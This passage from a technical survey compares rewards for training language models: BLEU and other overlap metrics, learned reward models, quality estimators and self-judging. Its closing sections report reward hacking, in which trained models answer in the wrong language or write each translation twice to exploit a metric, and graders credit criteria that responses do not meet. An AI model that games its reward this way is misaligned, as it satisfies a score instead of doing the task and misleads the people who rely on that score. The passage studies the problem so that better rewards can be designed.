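| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

Gemini ranked highest of these models on Chatbot Arena, yet training on its references achieved almost nothing, probably because they were too long. They averaged about 670 tokens, compared with about 300 for Claude's, while the model in training could write at most 512. Against a 670-token reference, lengthening an answer from 200 to 300 tokens triples the brevity penalty's multiplier, from 0.10 to 0.29, so length outweighs almost everything else in the score. Against a 300-token reference, the same change raises the multiplier only from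 0.61 to 1. Across all the reference writers in the preference test, agreement with users also fell as the difference in length between references and answers grew (a correlation of −0.78).

Machine-written references are cheap. Collecting them from four commercial models for all 50,000 prompts cost $352, mostly for Claude, because the experimental version of Gemini was free. A developer can therefore afford to choose references for their length as well as their quality.

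### What changed since 2016

Chang and colleagues credit stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms for their success where earlier attempts had been unstable or had degraded the text. Their experiments support the first two explanations. Llama-3.1-8B, which had seen little instruction data, first needed maximum-likelihood training on the whole pool of 50,000 examples, and training with BLEU as the reward then added only 3 points, compared with 10 for Qwen2.5-7B. The runs with references by different writers clearly show that the references matter. The paper does not compare GRPO with an older method such as REINFORCE without a baseline, so it is unclear how much group baselines contributed, though baselines had helped in Kiegeland and Kreutzer's translation experiments.

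Rewarding overlap with a reference can improve a model whose own answers are worse than the reference, but it lowers a better model towards the reference's quality. Chang and colleagues trained base models that often ignored the instruction altogether, so almost any competent reference was an improvement. Li and colleagues started from models that already followed instructions well, and many of their references were casual answers from the discussion site Reddit. Training on ROUGE-L made their model's answers worse, even though they used a modern model and GRPO.

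### Choosing among BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR

Elmakies, Aronowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO*, compared overlap metrics on IBM's Granite Speech models, which take a recording and a written request and respond in text. In one task, the model answered questions about passages from audiobooks, and a language model had written the reference answers. The table shows test scores for the two-billion-parameter model:

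| Training | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 51.3 | 53.0 | 91.2 |
| Maximum likelihood | 40.9 | 61.5 | 64.6 | 94.2 |
| BLEU reward | 44.9 | 64.9 | 68.5 | 94.5 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 38.0 | 65.4 | 59.3 | 93.6 |
| METEOR reward | 37.7 | 62.6 | 70.3 | 94.0 |

Each reward gave the best score on its own metric, but only the BLEU reward beat maximum likelihood on every metric. The model trained on BLEU scored half a point lower on ROUGE-L than the model trained on ROUGE-L, which scored seven points lower on BLEU.

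ROUGE credits an answer for covering the reference even when other words interrupt the match, and METEOR also accepts some variation in word form. Neither controls length as BLEU does. The drop under ROUGE-L may come from how it penalizes extra words. At a score of 0.65, adding a word raises the expected score only if the word has at least about a 33% chance of matching, so the model gains by leaving out less likely words. Shorter answers would then score lower on BLEU, which has a brevity penalty, and on METEOR, which gives most weight to recall. The paper reports no answer lengths that could confirm this.

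For English speech translated into German, the BLEU reward raised the BLEU score of the larger model, which has eight billion parameters, from 32.5 to 35.1, whereas maximum likelihood lowered it to 31.6. In these runs, training diverged without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, especially on larger datasets. Adding the reference to each group of sampled outputs helped translation but hurt question answering, perhaps because the model had never trained on that task and the references were too unlike its own answers. Elmakies and colleagues collected no human ratings. All their measures compare the output with a reference, so they can't detect an improvement that doesn't bring the output closer to the reference.

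### Rewards that compare meaning

BERTScore compares word vectors, so the paraphrase about the feline gets credit that it doesn't get under BLEU. As a GRPO reward in Chang and colleagues' experiments, BERTScore did as well as BLEU with the same five references (44.2). Its weakness is that nearly all texts score high, so only small differences separate good answers from bad ones. In the speech experiments, maximum-likelihood training raised BLEU by 13 points but raised BERTScore by only 3, from 91 before training. Li and colleagues found that training with a BERTScore reward lowered GPT-4's average rating of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 3.21 to 2.47 out of 5, and that of a three-billion-parameter model from 3.59 to 3.49.

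Their scorer trained on human ratings, PrefBERT, is a small network of 150 million parameters. It learned from 19,000 pairs of a reference and an output with ratings s from 1 to 5, which Li and colleagues rescale to (s − 1)/4 so that the reward lies between 0 and 1. Four of the researchers rated answers to 150 test prompts without knowing which model had written them:

| Reward | Reddit questions | Tasks based on web documents | General instructions |
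|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.31 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.40 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| BERTScore | 2.95 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| PrefBERT | 3.55 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

PrefBERT was the only one of these rewards that helped on all three kinds of prompt. The paper gives it an overall average of 3.36, which is inconsistent with the separate averages, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Human raters also judged ROUGE-L more favorably than GPT-4 did.

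The models trained on ROUGE-L and BERTScore tended to give generic answers. When asked to sort a list of AI technologies into categories, they defined each technology instead. The ROUGE-L model also repeated two-word phrases nearly twice as often as the starting model. Li and colleagues suggest that the training signal was too weak, since the average ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 during training. But GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so small differences still produce full-sized updates. A more likely problem is that many of those differences had little to do with quality.

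PrefBERT does not take the prompt as input, so it can assess whether an answer followed the instruction only by comparing the answer with the reference. It also needs human ratings for training. The generator trained with PrefBERT as its reward used structured formatting in 81% of its answers, up from 29%. Annotators often found this formatting more readable, but the increase may partly reflect a bias in PrefBERT's scoring.

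Another approach is to count only the words that carry facts, such as names and numbers. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reconstruct a text from the internal activations of a language model that had read it. One of their rewards was the overlap in names and numbers between the reconstruction and the original. They used it to select better and worse outputs for training instead of applying GRPO. The overlap rose from 0.232 to 0.242, while a score for recovering the overall meaning barely changed (0.254 to 0.249). Rewarding the meaning score raised it to 0.363 but lowered the overlap to 0.201. In a separate experiment, four rounds of training with a mixture of rewards improved recovery of both meaning and detail, but the share of heavily repetitive outputs rose from 0.6% to 28.4%.

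### The likelihood of the reference answer

Models that reason before answering allow a reward that involves no word matching at all. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, had the model write its reasoning c and then measured how probable this made the reference answer z:

R(c) = log π(z | x, c; θ)

The model doesn't have to write an answer, because one pass of the network over the reference gives the reward. Unlike BLEU, this reward depends on the parameters, so the gradient has an extra term:

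∇J = E[R(c) × ∇log π(c | x; θ) + ∇log π(z | x, c; θ)]

The first term is REINFORCE applied to the reasoning. The second is maximum-likelihood training on the reference, given that reasoning.

Using the probability instead of its logarithm fails on long answers. Suppose a reference has 100 tokens, and better reasoning raises the probability of each from 0.80 to 0.81. The log-probability of the whole reference rises from −22.3 to −21.1, a difference that training can use. Its probability rises from about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, and both values are practically zero.

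The researchers compared the two versions on mathematics problems with short answers and on written proofs. For proofs they measured the perplexity of the reference, where lower is better. These are the results for a three-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Training | Accuracy, greedy decoding | Accuracy, random sampling | Perplexity of proofs | Tokens of reasoning before a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
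| None | 21.2% | 16.6% | 3.27 | 226 |
| Maximum likelihood, no reasoning | 18.3% | 12.0% | 2.77 | 5 |
| Reward for correct answers | 55.9% | 55.4% | | |
| Probability of the reference | 56.5% | 53.3% | 3.27 | 225 |
| Log-probability of the reference | 56.8% | 44.2% | 2.77 | 5 |

On short answers, both versions did as well as the usual correctness reward when decoding was greedy. Unlike BLEU or a check of the final answer, they reward reasoning that makes the right answer more likely even if no sampled answer is correct yet. The log-probability version did worse under random sampling because it teaches the model to keep some probability on every plausible answer.

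On proofs, the log-probability reward only matched maximum likelihood, and the model achieved this by eliminating its reasoning, leaving only five formatting tokens. At the start of training, shorter reasoning went with a higher probability of the reference, so the model learned to shorten its reasoning and never returned to longer reasoning. Penalties that preserved the reasoning made the results worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that in an earlier study, a similar reward eventually surpassed maximum likelihood on long answers, with about ten times as much training. The reward also depends on the wording of one reference, and low perplexity on reference proofs does not show that the model can write good proofs itself.

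### The cost of scoring

Overlap metrics are much faster to compute than learned rewards. In Chang and colleagues' measurements, scoring one answer took 0.8 milliseconds with a fast BLEU implementation, 4.8 with the one they used in training, and 39 with the eight-billion-parameter reward model. At these speeds, scoring the 40,000 answers in their main runs one at a time would take about three minutes with the BLEU implementation used in training and 26 with the reward model.

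Filipek's TensorBLEU scores outputs on the graphics processor. To save memory, it lists only the token sequences that occur in the current batch, and it counts them for all the texts at once. A batch of 256 outputs and 256 references, each 1,024 tokens long, contains at most about 520,000 different four-token sequences. A table of every possible four-token sequence from a vocabulary of 50,000 would need about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store. Even on an inexpensive graphics processor, scoring was up to 13 times faster than on the main processor.

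In a run the size of Chang and colleagues', scoring with BLEU saves a modest amount of time. The larger benefit is that developers don't have to collect human preferences, train a reward model on them, or keep that model in memory alongside the generator.

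## Reward models that replace the reference

BLEU, BERTScore and PrefBERT all need a reference for every input, but untranslated sentences and unsummarized articles are far more plentiful than inputs with references.

To train on such text, developers can replace BLEU with a reward model, a network that learns from outputs with known scores or human judgments and then scores each new output using only the input and that output. They mainly have to choose whether the network learns to predict a metric, a human rating, or which of two outputs people prefer.

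### Predicting BLEU from the source sentence

In *Sequence Prediction with Unlabeled Data by Reward Function Learning* (2017), Wu, Zhao and colleagues trained a network to predict BLEU from a source sentence and a candidate translation. They had 153,326 German sentences with English references from the IWSLT 2014 talks, and added the same number of German sentences from the 2015 edition without their translations.

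The reward network closely resembles the translator. One part encodes the German sentence, and another reads the English output token by token. After each token, the network predicts how much that token changed the BLEU score:

rₜ = BLEU(y₁, …, yₜ; z) − BLEU(y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; z)

Computing the true value of rₜ requires the reference z, but predicting it does not. Training minimizes the squared difference between the two.

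The network does not see the reference, so the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average score over the plausible references, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose three translators in four would write "the cat sat on the mat" and the fourth would write "the cat sat on a mat". The best predictions for the complete sentences are then 0.88 for the first version and 0.65 for the second. Scoring against a single reference would give 1 to the version that matches it and 0.54 to the other.

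A more serious difficulty is that almost every possible sequence of English words has a BLEU score of zero. A network trained on arbitrary sequences could achieve a tiny error by always predicting zero. Wu and colleagues therefore trained it only on the translator's own outputs, which usually score above zero once the translator has had some training. REINFORCE needs rewards for no other outputs. Since the translator keeps changing, the reward network has to keep learning alongside it:

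1. Train the translator by maximum likelihood on the sentences with references.
2. Freeze the translator and train the reward network on its outputs for those sentences.
3. Pick a sentence at random, with or without a reference, and sample a translation from a slowly updated copy of the translator.
4. If the sentence has a reference, compute the true token rewards and update the reward network towards them.
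5. If it has no reference, take the token rewards from a slowly updated copy of the reward network and multiply them by 0.5.
6. Add up each token's own reward and all later ones, subtract a baseline, and update the translator with REINFORCE.
7. Move both copies a tenth of the way towards the current networks and return to step 3.

To test the learned reward, the researchers replaced it with random numbers and with the true BLEU score, which they could compute because translations of the additional sentences did exist. The table shows BLEU with greedy decoding:

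| Reward for the additional sentences | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| None (sentences not used) | 22.6 | 20.92 |
| Random | 21.4 | 19.44 |
| Learned | 23.1 | 21.64 |
| True BLEU | 23.9 | 22.10 |

Random rewards made the translator worse, so the gain did not come merely from seeing more German. The learned reward achieved 61% of the gain from true rewards on the test set, but only 38% on the validation set. It also did better than maximum-likelihood training on the translator's own outputs for the additional sentences. That training reached 20.10 and does not distinguish good outputs from bad ones. For headlines, the learned reward raised ROUGE-2 from 12.15 to 12.89.

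These gains are modest for twice as many input sentences. On the same translation test, REINFORCE with Bahdanau and colleagues' critic as its baseline had reached 22.24 without extra sentences. Making better use of the existing references therefore helped at least as much as adding new text.

### How a reward network differs from a critic

The critic of Bahdanau and colleagues also gives feedback on single tokens, but it takes the reference and the output as input, whereas the reward network takes the source and the output. The reward network's task is harder, because judging whether an English phrase fits a German sentence is close to knowing how to translate it, but the network can score translations of sentences that nobody has translated.

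The two networks also predict different things. The critic estimates the score still to come after each possible next token, which depends on how the translator will continue. The reward network estimates how much the latest token has already changed the score, regardless of how the translator continues. The translator's training adds up these changes in step 6.

### Regression on human ratings

A network that learns to predict BLEU also learns BLEU's faults. If references rarely say "feline", the network will give "a feline was sitting on the rug" a low score, however well it translates the source. Human ratings avoid this problem because they don't depend on the wording of a reference. The network can learn them by regression, which minimizes the average of

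(human rating − predicted rating)²

Kreutzer and colleagues did this with their students' ratings of 800 translations. Quality estimation models for translation now learn from much larger collections of ratings. Of these models, recent studies most often use COMETKiwi as a reward. It takes the source and the translation as input and learns from professional translators' ratings. The related metric COMET also takes a reference. Both are pretrained language models trained further on ratings, so they already encode some information about the languages before that further training.

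A good metric is not necessarily a good reward. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) point out that a metric has to rank outputs at every level of quality, while a reward mainly has to separate the best outputs from mediocre ones. Regression doesn't directly optimize for this separation, because it penalizes an error of 0.1 equally whether or not the error reverses the order of two outputs for the same input.

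### Learning from comparisons

Pairwise training aims at the order itself. A person sees two outputs for the same input and picks the better one. The reward model r gives each output a number, and training minimizes

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The function σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) turns the difference d into the model's estimate of the probability that people prefer the first output. This is the Bradley-Terry model.

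Suppose a rater prefers the complete paraphrase "a feline was sitting on the rug" to the fragment "the cat sat on", although BLEU ranks the fragment higher. If the reward model scores the paraphrase 0.5 and the fragment 1.5, the difference is −1. The model's estimated probability that people prefer the paraphrase is then 27%, and the loss is 1.31. Training raises the paraphrase's score and lowers the fragment's. When the difference reaches +1, the estimated probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. The updates shrink as the difference grows, because their size is proportional to 1 minus the estimated probability.

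This loss depends only on differences in reward between outputs for the same input. Adding 10 to the reward of every summary of one article would leave it unchanged, so a reward of 2 for one article may not mean the same as a reward of 2 for another. This does not affect GRPO, because it compares outputs within a group for the same input.

### From ROUGE to learned rewards in summarization

ROUGE scores averaged over many documents rank summarization systems fairly reliably. Böhm and colleagues tested whether ROUGE can also rank several summaries of the same article, as training requires. They used an existing dataset in which five crowd workers had rated each of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. Each article had one human-written summary and four by different systems, including two models by Paulus and colleagues.

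The rank correlation with the average rating was 0.29 for ROUGE-1, 0.26 for ROUGE-2 and 0.27 for ROUGE-L. The researchers called a summary good if its average rating was at least halfway from neutral to the top of the scale and it was one of the two best for its article. Only 39% of the summaries that ROUGE-L identified as good met this definition. None of the 12 reference-based metrics tested reached 50%.

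Their own reward model takes only the article and the summary as input. A pretrained language model, BERT, turns each text into a vector, and a small network on top produces the reward. The researchers did not fine-tune BERT because they had so few ratings. Converting the ratings into comparisons gave up to 10 pairs per article, and the pairwise loss generally worked better than regression on the same data. The best version correlated significantly better with the ratings than any of the 12 metrics did, although it used no reference.

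Böhm and colleagues then used this reward to train summarizers that select sentences from the article and others that write new ones. People rated the resulting summaries higher than those from the best supervised systems and from systems trained on ROUGE.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) used much larger models and far more judgments, almost 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The reward model started as a summarizer trained by maximum likelihood, with a new output layer that produces a single number. The researchers then used PPO to train another copy of the summarizer on this reward, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

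The project alternated between collecting comparisons and retraining. This serves the same purpose as the joint updates of Wu and colleagues, which keep the reward model accurate on the summarizer's or translator's latest outputs. But a BLEU score for a new output takes almost no effort to compute, whereas a new comparison takes a person's time. The researchers trained the labelers closely and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%).

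Labelers preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the reward over the references 61% of the time. They preferred those from a model ten times larger, which had only imitated the references, 43% of the time. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on the reward did better still. Its summaries were longer than the references, but labelers preferred them about 65% of the time even after an adjustment for length. They gave the top score of 7 to 45% of its summaries and 23% of the references.

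The references were summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, so they were not a high standard. Maximum-likelihood training aims to reproduce them, flaws included, which limits what imitation can achieve. A reward learned from comparisons does not have this limit. Stiennon and colleagues also found that human judges preferred summaries from a model trained on their reward to those from a model trained on ROUGE. The judges were labelers trained for the project, so their preference shows that the summaries met the project's definition of quality, which other readers might not share.

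### A quality estimator as the reward in translation

Translation researchers can use COMETKiwi as a reward without collecting new ratings, but they then need metrics or judges not used in training to show that the translations have improved.

*Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa, 2026) trains two versions of NLLB-200, a translation model that covers 200 languages, with 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters. NLLB-200 is a sequence-to-sequence model, in which one part encodes the source and another generates the translation. The reward is the average of two scores, both computed from the source and the translation. The first is COMETKiwi. The second measures how close the source and the translation are when LaBSE, a multilingual network, converts them into vectors. The LaBSE score is meant to catch fluent translations that have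 the wrong meaning.

GRPO training used about 1,000 English sentences for each of 13 target languages. The researchers evaluated the models mainly with chrF++, which measures the overlap of short character sequences with a reference and was not used in the reward. The larger model improved in every language, by 1.4 points on average, with gains ranging from 0.12 points for Yoruba to 5.03 for Traditional Chinese.

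Maximum-likelihood training of the smaller model on the same sentences, with references, raised chrF++ by an average of 1.1 points after one pass and 2.1 after three, compared with 1.7 for GRPO without references. These averages come from the paper's main table, but its text gives lower GRPO gains for some languages, such as 3.94 instead of 5.07 for Traditional Chinese. In a blind comparison of 50 translations per language, annotators preferred the GRPO-trained model's output in 68% of cases for Traditional Chinese and the original model's in 8%. They had no significant preference for Turkish, Bengali or Polish, where chrF++ had risen by less than two points.

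Garcia-Estrada and colleagues conclude that the gains tend to be largest where the original model was weakest. Their data support this only for Traditional Chinese, which the original model often confused with Simplified Chinese. Across the other 12 languages, those with higher original scores tended to gain more (correlation 0.67). Scores in different scripts are hard to compare, however, so neither pattern reliably predicts which languages will benefit.

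The estimator's quality also varies by language. LaBSE ranked Yoruba translations of known quality more accurately than COMETKiwi did (correlations of 0.94 and 0.81 in magnitude). COMETKiwi's training data contained little Yoruba. Both networks were trained on translated text or ratings of it, so the method removes the need for references only at the last stage of training. It may not work for a language that neither network was trained on.

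### Adding post-editing

*PEGRL* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reference and changes how the model explores. Its reward is the sum of COMETKiwi and an overlap metric, chrF++ or BLEU, so it depends on the source, the translation and a reference. The base models are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

For each source sentence, the model writes eight drafts and then eight edits of each draft. GRPO compares the eight edits of a draft with each other. A draft's reward is the average reward of its edits, so training favours drafts that are easy to turn into good translations. An edit that leaves a draft unchanged gets no reward unless the draft is rated very highly.

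Comparing edits of a single draft reduces noise because it removes the variation in reward between drafts, leaving only the variation among that draft's edits. The training therefore gives the editing part of the gradient eight times the weight of the drafting part. This biases the gradient estimate but gave better results than equal weights in the paper's tests.

The main comparison is with MT-R1-Zero, a method that uses GRPO on translations alone. Both methods had the same reward, data and number of samples. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model on English-Finnish news and other texts:

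| Training | chrF++ | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.86 | 51.92 | 58.15 |
| Translation only (MT-R1-Zero) | 47.45 | 62.16 | 69.79 |
| Translation and post-editing | 49.02 | 67.90 | 76.49 |

The reward did not include XCOMET, although XCOMET belongs to the same family of metrics as COMETKiwi. Two language models that were not used in training also judged the translations. Gemini 3 Pro preferred the post-edited Finnish translations in 540 of 998 cases and MT-R1-Zero's in 310. For Chinese to English, where the researchers used the smallest model, the result was almost even (459 to 453).

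The final translations also benefit from a second pass at test time, which MT-R1-Zero lacks. In a smaller experiment, though, the unedited drafts scored higher than MT-R1-Zero's translations, so post-editing improved the training as well as the final text.

### The model as its own judge

*SSR-Zero* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) removed the separate reward model. Qwen2.5-7B, a language model without instruction training, both translates and judges. It writes 16 translations of each sentence, then rates each translation from 0 to 100 given only the source and the translation. The prompt requires a zero for text in the wrong language or with added commentary. The reward is this rating divided by 100, plus 1 for following the required format. GRPO training used about 13,000 English and Chinese sentences and no references.

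The researchers compared this with other rewards for the same base model. They evaluated everything with XCOMET, which reads a reference, and with a larger version of COMETKiwi. The table shows averages over three test sets:

| Reward | COMETKiwi, Chinese to English | XCOMET, Chinese to English | COMETKiwi, English to Chinese | XCOMET, English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.4 | 79.5 | 71.5 | 79.1 |
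| Frozen copy of the base model as judge | 81.7 | 91.8 | 79.9 | 88.1 |
| The model's own current judgment | 82.1 | 92.6 | 82.8 | 90.0 |
| COMETKiwi | 83.4 | 92.4 | 83.9 | 89.6 |
| Own judgment plus COMET | 83.3 | 92.7 | 83.6 | 90.8 |

Yang and colleagues average the two metrics and conclude that COMETKiwi is a better reward than the model's own judgment. The separate scores cast doubt on this, because COMETKiwi has the advantage only on the metric related to it, and the model's own judgment does slightly better on XCOMET in both directions. The paper also reports results for a model trained on COMET alone, but they match its Gemini 1.5 Pro results in every column, which suggests a copying error.

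A judge that changes with the translator worked better than a frozen copy, possibly because learning to translate also improves the model's ability to judge. Nothing outside the model corrects its judgment, whereas in the method of Wu and colleagues, true BLEU scores keep correcting the reward network. Yang and colleagues argue that GRPO tolerates an unreliable judge because it needs only the relative order of the translations in a group.

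Much of the gain over the base model reflects abilities the base model already had. Adding a single example translation to the prompt raised the base model's XCOMET score from 79.5 to 89.4 for Chinese to English and from 79.1 to 84.4 for English to Chinese, about three quarters and half of the gain from training, respectively. A fairer comparison is with the instruction-trained version of the same model. Two bilingual annotators rated 200 translations in each direction and gave the self-trained model 85.7 out of 100 for English to Chinese, against 82.9 for the instruction-trained one. For Chinese to English, the ratings were 91.1 and 89.7.

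Adding the reference to the judge's instructions did not help consistently. It raised the average of the two metrics by 0.4 points in one translation direction and lowered it by 1.1 in the other. A judge that already knows both languages well may get nearly all the information it can use from the source.

### Scoring a group of outputs together

Language models that judge one translation at a time often give several candidates the same top score. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the top score to between 28% and 64% of translations, depending on the dataset. If all candidates in a group get the same score, GRPO gets no training signal from that group.

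Showing the judge all the candidates at once makes their differences easier to detect. For a Chinese sign that means customers pay 75% of the price, DeepSeek-R1 gave both "75% off" and "25% off" 10 out of 10 when it scored them separately. When it scored them together, it gave "75% off" 1 and the correct translation, "25% off", 10.

Yang and colleagues trained a reward model that reads the source and up to four candidate translations, writes a comparison, ranks the candidates and scores each one. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B on groups of Chinese-English translations that Gemini had ranked, then used reinforcement learning to reward it mainly for the share of pairs it ordered correctly. On a test set full of idioms and slang, it rated an expert's translation above a machine's in 74% of cases, compared with 47% for the largest COMETKiwi model and 59% for a model trained with the pairwise loss.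 The three were much closer on ordinary text, where COMETKiwi was slightly ahead for English to German and English to Russian.

The researchers then used each reward to train the same translator, also based on Qwen2.5-7B, with four samples per sentence. They evaluated the translations with BLEURT, a learned metric that compares them with a reference, and with gpt-oss-120b as a judge:

| Reward | BLEURT, Chinese to English | Judge, Chinese to English | BLEURT, English to Chinese | Judge, English to Chinese |
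|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 67.1 | 85.5 | 60.0 | 76.8 |
| BLEURT (needs a reference) | 68.7 | 88.2 | 67.1 | 85.5 |
| COMETKiwi | 68.7 | 88.8 | 65.3 | 84.5 |
| Pairwise-loss model | 68.1 | 88.9 | 60.2 | 77.0 |
| Language model, one output at a time | 68.6 | 89.0 | 44.3 | 45.5 |
| Language model, whole group | 67.4 | 89.9 | 64.8 | 87.9 |

From Chinese to English, every reward helped by a similar amount. From English to Chinese, scoring one output at a time ruined the translator, which often answered in English (the next section covers this kind of exploitation). The group reward avoided this and did best according to the judge, but by BLEURT, COMETKiwi was slightly better in both directions. The paper has no human ratings of the final translations to settle the disagreement. The translator also improved on its starting point according to two other language models and another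 metric, MetricX-24, but the paper does not use these to compare the rewards.

The headline gain is in translation from English into seven other languages, where BLEURT rose by 7.5 points and the score from a DeepSeek-R1 judge by 15.9. The starting model was unusually weak there because its initial training had covered only Chinese and English. A version initially trained in all the languages, which translates without reasoning first, scored 63.2 on BLEURT before any reinforcement learning, only about 1.4 points below the final score of 64.7.

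Group scoring is slower than COMETKiwi because the judge has to generate a written comparison, although one comparison covers all four candidates. Yang and colleagues also note that the best of four bad translations can still get a high score. Under GRPO, an absolute score would not solve this, because subtracting the group's average removes the information about the group's overall quality.

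## Why training against a learned reward becomes unstable

A learned reward is a prediction of quality, so training can raise the reward without improving the output. Researchers call this overoptimization when further training raises the reward but no longer improves quality, and reward hacking when the generator exploits a flaw in the reward. Training becomes unstable for four main reasons: the generator may produce outputs unlike any the reward model learned from, training may select outputs that the reward overestimates, the reward may not penalize some kinds of error at all, and retraining the reward model may change the target. These problems often occur together but need different remedies.

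### Outputs unlike the reward model's training data

A reward model is usually trained on outputs that the generator produced before training against the reward began. That training then changes the generator, so the reward model has to score text unlike any it was trained on. This mismatch, called distribution shift, can cause large errors in the reward model's scores.

*RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in a model trained to translate Chinese video subtitles into English. The subtitles had no reference translations, so GPT-4o wrote good translations and the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Chat, wrote poorer ones. A 72-billion-parameter reward model trained on these pairs picked the better translation 99.5% of the time. During GRPO training, the reward rose steadily and the outputs kept a normal length. But the translations were worse than those of a model trained only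 to imitate GPT-4o's, and some contained material that was not in the source. When GPT-4o scored the translations, the gap between them and its own first narrowed and then widened.

The 99.5% accuracy was a poor guide because the reward model only had to tell two translators apart, and it may have done so by style. Suppose its training pairs contrast "the cat sat on the mat" with "the cat sit at mat". These pairs don't show that "the cat sat on the mat and purred" is wrong if the source doesn't mention purring, and that sentence is as fluent as the good examples. GPT-4o is also not a neutral judge, since it wrote the translations that the model was learning to match.

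### Selection of overestimated outputs

A reward model makes errors even on familiar outputs, and training favours the outputs whose scores those errors raise. Picking the highest-scoring of n samples has the same effect and is easier to calculate. Suppose the quality of a model's translations averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, and the reward model adds a random error that also has a standard deviation of 10. The table describes the highest-scoring translation. In the last column, one output in 100 is nonsense with a quality of 20 that the reward model always ranks first.

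| Samples | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Winner's quality, with some nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 65 | 57 | 56 |
| 16 | 75 | 62 | 56 |
| 64 | 83 | 67 | 44 |
| 256 | 90 | 70 | 24 |

With purely random errors, the score increasingly overstates the quality as the number of samples grows, but the quality still improves. Quality falls only in the last column, where the reward model makes a large, consistent error on a rare kind of output. Drawing more samples raises the chance of including that output from low to almost certain. Policy gradients have the same tendency, though it acts gradually, because they make each overestimated sample more likely to appear again.

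Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimized a small model's score, the large model's score first rose and then fell. The large model's score followed d(α − βd) when they picked the best of n samples and d(α − β log d) when they used reinforcement learning. Here d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one, and α and β depend on the reward model. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the decline.

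*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar divergence with a newer kind of reward. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, such as "mentions the maximum dose". A language model, the grader, decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models from different companies, none of them used in training, graded the results with the same rubrics.

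With the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria the grader had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% for medical questions and from 63% to 75% for science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters followed the same pattern as the 7-billion-parameter model when trained on medical questions with the weak grader.

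On the untrained model's responses, the weak grader had wrongly credited only 10% of the medical criteria. Errors were much more common among new credits, as the selection effect predicts. The share of errors among new credits could also rise because real improvements become rarer late in training, so the rise doesn't prove that the model was increasingly exploiting the grader. HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, gives better evidence of harm. The score of the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong grader, the score was still rising at the end of training.

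### Errors that the reward ignores

Some rewards give high scores to obvious failures. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained translation models with MetricX, a quality estimator that scores translations from −25 (worst) to 0 (best). For an English sentence that the model should have translated into Chinese, MetricX gave −2.36 to a Korean translation and −3.08 to an English paraphrase, both close to the top of the scale. MetricX checks whether the meaning matches, but its input doesn't include the requested language.

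LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a model that translates about 100 languages, answered in the wrong language 7.67% of the time before GRPO training on MetricX alone and 92.43% of the time afterward. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, learned to write every translation twice, though the larger models did not. MetricX can also score a translation against a reference, which follows the translation in its input, so the second copy was apparently scored as a reference that the first copy matched perfectly.

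Combining two rewards can create the same problem. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) added the learned metric BLEURT to a readability score to get translations that were both accurate and easy to read. Before training on English-to-Chinese translation, 14.7% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's outputs were not in Chinese. After training, the share was 68.7% with GRPO and 70.7% with Dr. GRPO.

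An example from their English-Japanese experiments shows why. A simple English paraphrase scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT, while a real Japanese translation scored 0.40 and 0.69. BLEURT alone correctly ranks the translation higher, but the paraphrase has the higher total, 1.56 to 1.09. The previous section's translator, which often answered in English after training on a language model's separate ratings, was probably also trained on a reward that gave too little weight to using the right language.

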